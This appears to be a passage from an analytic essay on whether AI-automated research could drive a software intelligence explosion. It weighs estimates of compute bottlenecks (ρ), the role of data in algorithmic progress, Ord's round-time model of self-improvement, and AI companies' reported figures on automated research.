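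These ceilings on speed also don't account for ideas getting harder to find, which Bloom and colleagues found in other fields. Once a company reached its ceiling, each further advance would take more research than the last, and adding researchers would no longer provide it, so progress would slow down again.

### Two estimates of ρ

Davidson (2025) reports in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that economists' estimates of ρ for the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI had used an estimate for American manufacturing, about −0.4, to suggest that a software explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. But manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research.

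Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate ρ directly for AI research from how companies respond to prices. They collected figures on staff, wages, computing power and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company then buys exactly ten times as much of it per researcher, the split of its spending between the two stays the same, and ρ is zero. If it buys more than that, it is replacing labour with computing power, and ρ is positive. If it buys less, ρ is negative.

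They report their results as an elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). A σ above 1 means that the inputs are substitutes. Their basic model gives a σ of 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6, which would mean that fixed computing power sets no ceiling.

As AI models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. So in another version of the model, Whitfill and Wu changed one input to the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive even as computing power became cheaper, because the largest models grew so quickly. Companies still shifted their spending towards these experiments, as they would if they couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would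 mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

So the same 27 yearly observations suggest either that there is no ceiling or that progress has already reached it. The data are also poor. The staff figures include people in sales and operations, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess many of the wages. They assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. A different constant fraction wouldn't affect the estimate of σ, but a fraction that changed over the years could badly distort it.

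The disagreement between the two versions is still informative because it comes from whether small experiments predict results in large models, which researchers could investigate. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, a company can run a thousand of them for the price of one full-size test.

### Reasons to doubt the formula

Davidson accepts that computing power might limit an explosion but doubts that the economists' estimates show when it would. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to machinery typically varies about twofold. An explosion would increase labour many thousandfold while the hardware stayed the same, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. Estimates over longer periods also tend to give a ρ closer to zero. This may be because firms need time to reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful, which automated researchers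 could do in days.

Most of the studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, whereas an intelligence explosion would produce better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at their company were as good as its best. The median answer was six times as fast. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers couldn't exceed that speed. Either the eight researchers were too optimistic or −0.4 is too low. Their answers are only guesses, though. Davidson himself thinks the ceiling on the speedup must be above ten, and is probably above 30, but he bases this largely on similar conversations.

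Davidson also argues that a company can run more experiments on the same hardware. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the company can train twice as many models of a given ability. One objection is that it still can't run more experiments at close to full size. Davidson answers that progress in algorithms didn't slow down over the past ten years, even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell because the largest models grew faster than the supply of processors. This is a good reason to doubt that full-size experiments are strictly necessary. But the number of researchers and the total computing power both grew a great deal in those years, and either could have made up for the loss.

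A reader of Davidson's post pointed out that the formula treats the two inputs alike, so it also limits what better computers can achieve with a fixed number of researchers. Suppose today's AI companies had only a man with an abacus to do their calculations. With a ρ of about −0.4, the formula would imply that no computer, however fast, could speed up their progress more than a few times. This absurd result shows that a ceiling calculated from today's position depends on the assumption that today's balance of labour and computing power is roughly right.

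The formula's most doubtful assumption may be that ρ is constant. In the example of the 1,024 hypotheses, thought could replace all but ten of the experiments. If AI research works like that, ρ would start high and fall as researchers got better at choosing experiments, and data from the early years would make the later limit look looser than it is.

Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. If so, computing power would hardly restrict the early stages of an explosion but might well stop the later ones. He puts the chance of a very large explosion at 10% to 40%, where "very large" means software gains equivalent to at least 100,000 times as much training computing power, in less than a year and without extra hardware.

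### How much algorithmic progress is data

Every forecast also requires an estimate of the pace of software progress so far, which nobody measures directly. Analysts take the improvement in AI models, subtract the part they attribute to extra computing power and call the rest "algorithmic progress". The remainder therefore includes everything else that made the models better, such as better training data.

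Beren Millidge thinks much of what is called algorithmic progress comes from data, and he proposes that forecasters count data separately from algorithms and computing power. But he admits in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that he offers no detailed evidence and that his claim is "theoretically just vibes", based on his experience of the work. On the other side, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI, which argues that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the data they have. If that is right, a shortage of data shouldn't stop algorithmic progress. Neither Millidge nor Ho has isolated the share of progress that comes from data.

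Even the total is uncertain. Ho and his colleagues found in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given ability fell about threefold a year. Ho's 2026 figure, which also covers the later stages of training, is tenfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses only models released from 2023 to 2025 and estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold fall. That estimate is based on the models that reach a given ability with the least computing power, and these often learn from the output of stronger models. Some of the gain may therefore come from data generated by models that needed more computing power.

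*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also counts this copying from stronger models as a gain from data, along with material bought from human experts. It attributes much of the other progress to adjustments for a particular model size or type of hardware. Engineers never run out of adjustments to make, because models and hardware keep changing, but each set has a limit.

The size of the models causes a further problem. Cunningham and colleagues describe research by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that better algorithms saved about 2.5-fold a year in the largest models but only 1.5-fold in small ones. Some inventions may be valuable only when a company has enough computing power to exploit them. To show how much this could matter, Cunningham and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which

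capability = min(A, T) × T,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. Past progress would then exaggerate what automated researchers could do with a fixed number of processors. It would also be harder to test ideas cheaply, because an invention that pays off only in large models would look like a failure in a small one. A more hopeful possibility is that researchers invented algorithms for large models because their companies kept building larger ones, and would have found others if the hardware had stayed the same.

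*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models an intelligence explosion that requires rapid improvement in both capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If it grows too slowly, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. Efficiency is the amount of work a given computer gets through on the tasks AI can do. Without gains in efficiency, automating more tasks only spreads the same processors across more work.

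Tadepalli finds that capability is probably improving fast enough to keep progress from fading. Efficiency is borderline, because each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and progress would fade if that figure were below 2. In simulations that varied every input across the published estimates, an explosion occurred 49% of the time, though Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress mattered more than all the other inputs together. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

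On these central figures, if only a tenth of the measured growth in efficiency came from data that people supplied, and that supply stopped, efficiency would fall below the threshold. The model also makes an explosion easier by counting the computing power that runs automated researchers but not what their experiments use, so a shortage of experiments can't stop an explosion in the model.

### The time each round takes

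Many models of an intelligence explosion use the equation dA/dt = kA^r, in which an AI's ability *A* grows faster the higher it already is. If *r* is greater than 1, ability becomes infinite in a finite time. Nobody expects this literally, but people use such curves to argue that progress could become extremely fast.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that the equation assumes improvements feed back continuously. In reality, somebody has to finish a better system before it can help build the next one. Ord therefore treats self-improvement as a series of rounds, where round *n* takes a time Tₙ and adds a finite amount to ability. He proves that ability becomes infinite by some date only if both of these are true:

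- The round times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- Ability keeps growing past every level as the rounds continue.

If the times taken by successive rounds of self-improvement add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to an infinite one. If the times have a finite total, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and even small gains can then add up without limit.

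The round times therefore have to approach zero quickly. Rounds of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on fit into 4 years. But rounds of 1 year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on add up to an unlimited amount of time, although each is shorter than the last. Larger gains per round can't make up for round times that shrink too slowly.

A round of self-improvement can't be shorter than the experiments it has to wait for. Suppose that the first round takes 12 months of thinking, and that the thinking time halves with each round. Without any waiting, infinitely many rounds would fit into 24 months. If each round also needs an experiment that takes one month, the first ten rounds take about 34 months, and each later round takes about a month, however fast the thinking becomes. If ability doubles every round, it then grows about 4,000-fold a year, so the one-month minimum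 rules out infinite growth in a finite time but still allows fast progress.

Ord makes the same point about danger. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, society would face a decade's worth of progress every year. He expects growth to accelerate as rounds speed up from human to machine pace, then continue at a fast but steady rate until some other limit takes over.

The minimum time for a round of self-improvement depends on what the round involves. Ord's examples range from seconds for redesigning the software around a model, to months for improving how companies train models, to decades for developing a new way of making chips. The quickest rounds change only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out soon. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report how long their rounds of training take.

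Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a compatible result. In his model, R measures the boost that each improvement gives to later research relative to the growing difficulty of further progress. If R is above 1, improvements amplify each other, but at a rate of at most ln(R)/τ, where τ is the time it takes for an improvement to produce a better research system. If R is 2 and τ is six months, an initial gain takes at least six months to double. Adding researchers wouldn't raise this limit unless they also shortened τ.

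### What the companies report

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, but outsiders can't check most of them.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Tadepalli explains that the company sorted its work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it, but published only the totals. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

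The share of the work Claude does is different from the gain in speed. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would get done only about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude presumably also speeds up the work that people lead. Staff surveyed for the launch of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, thought AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues, who report this figure, consider it very likely an overestimate. In a survey by the evaluation group METR, technical workers estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

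Anthropic has also reported a 52-fold speed-up of training code by Claude, but no sustained doubling of its overall progress. These two findings are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues describe what happens when AI improves only one of a job's two necessary parts. If each part uses half the computing power and AI makes one of them 52 times as efficient, the whole job becomes only 1.96 times as efficient. The researchers expect such "growth spurts" to be common, because AI will be better at some parts of the work than at others.

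The staff's fourfold estimate can also be consistent with the missing doubling. In the formula with equal weights, quadrupling labour while keeping computing power the same would double the speed of progress if ρ were zero and multiply it by about 1.8 if ρ were −0.4. A shortage of experiments would therefore explain the figures, but so would staff overestimating how much AI helps them.

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes a study of the public code for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The share of working days on which contributors added work that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. That is a large increase, but it covers only programming, and most AI research involves more than that.

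Cunningham and colleagues used the companies' figures to estimate whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Their condition is roughly

r × u × 6.5 > 1,

where *r* is the return to research, *u* is the proportional increase in research productivity from one extra point on the index, and 6.5 is the estimated gain in points when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). They take *r* to be 1, because efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. Each extra point would then have to make research about 15% more productive.

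To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI gave researchers no help at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, each point raised their productivity by about 9%, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. They conclude that progress isn't yet self-sustaining, but that each point probably helps more than it used to. If AI only doubled researchers' productivity, each point added about 4%.

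The conclusion could easily be wrong, because it assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year. With Ho's tenfold figure and everything else unchanged, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which the 9% estimate already exceeds. If the threefold figure is right but half of the growth came from better data, *r* would be 0.5 and the threshold would rise to about 31%. Whether the condition is already met or still a long way off could therefore depend on how the dispute over data is resolved.

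Cunningham and colleagues add that an acceleration might be limited to work that can be tested quickly and scored clearly, such as making algorithms more efficient. That would not resolve Reed's doubts about other fields.

### Weak judgement or scarce experiments

If progress hasn't doubled, AI researchers may be choosing poor experiments, or choosing good ones and waiting for processors to run them. Poor judgement is a shortage of intelligence, which a better model could fix within months. A better model would help much less with a shortage of processors.

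Some of the evidence points to judgement as a limit. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. The agents could evidently run experiments, so they seem to have had trouble deciding what to do and what the results meant. However, two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be overly critical of other people's answers to their own research questions.

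Reports that Cunningham and colleagues collected from AI companies fit this pattern. Models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but did badly at complicated debugging. In optimisation, a model gets a score after every attempt, so it can succeed by trying many things, whereas in debugging, it has to work out which of many possible causes to investigate.

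Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay, argues that judgement of this kind is central to the field. Researchers look through their data, build intuitions and sometimes risk a large training run on a hunch. The essay gives the example of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers added a small set of artificial examples of following instructions and found that it also improved at mathematics and reasoning. The essay calls this a lucky find that steady optimisation would probably not have produced. A reader replied that forecasts such as *AI 2027* get their largest speed-ups from AI that beats people at all of AI research, including its messy parts. The essay and these forecasts disagree mainly about how long it would take to build such a system.

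AI's judgement may already be improving. Anthropic compared the decisions that its researchers and its models made during AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models released in 2025 made better decisions than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the two rejected results, unless a project can be poor even when every decision about the next step is good, for example because it wasn't worth starting.

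Evidence that experiments are scarce is harder to find, because companies publish little about how they use their processors. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to programming by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The company was evidently willing to give up some experiments for more automated labour, which suggests that it didn't see experiments as its only constraint. But it didn't report the starting share, so the current share could still be small.

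A company could distinguish between the two explanations by giving human and AI teams the same kind of research problem and randomly assigning each team 100 or 1,000 experiments. If people found five improvements with 100 experiments and AI found one, AI's judgement would be the problem, and the size of the gap would show how many experiments better judgement could save. If both found five with 100 and far more with 1,000, the number of experiments would be the limit. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar trial that varies labour and computing power, and accept that it would be expensive. Their cheapest alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.
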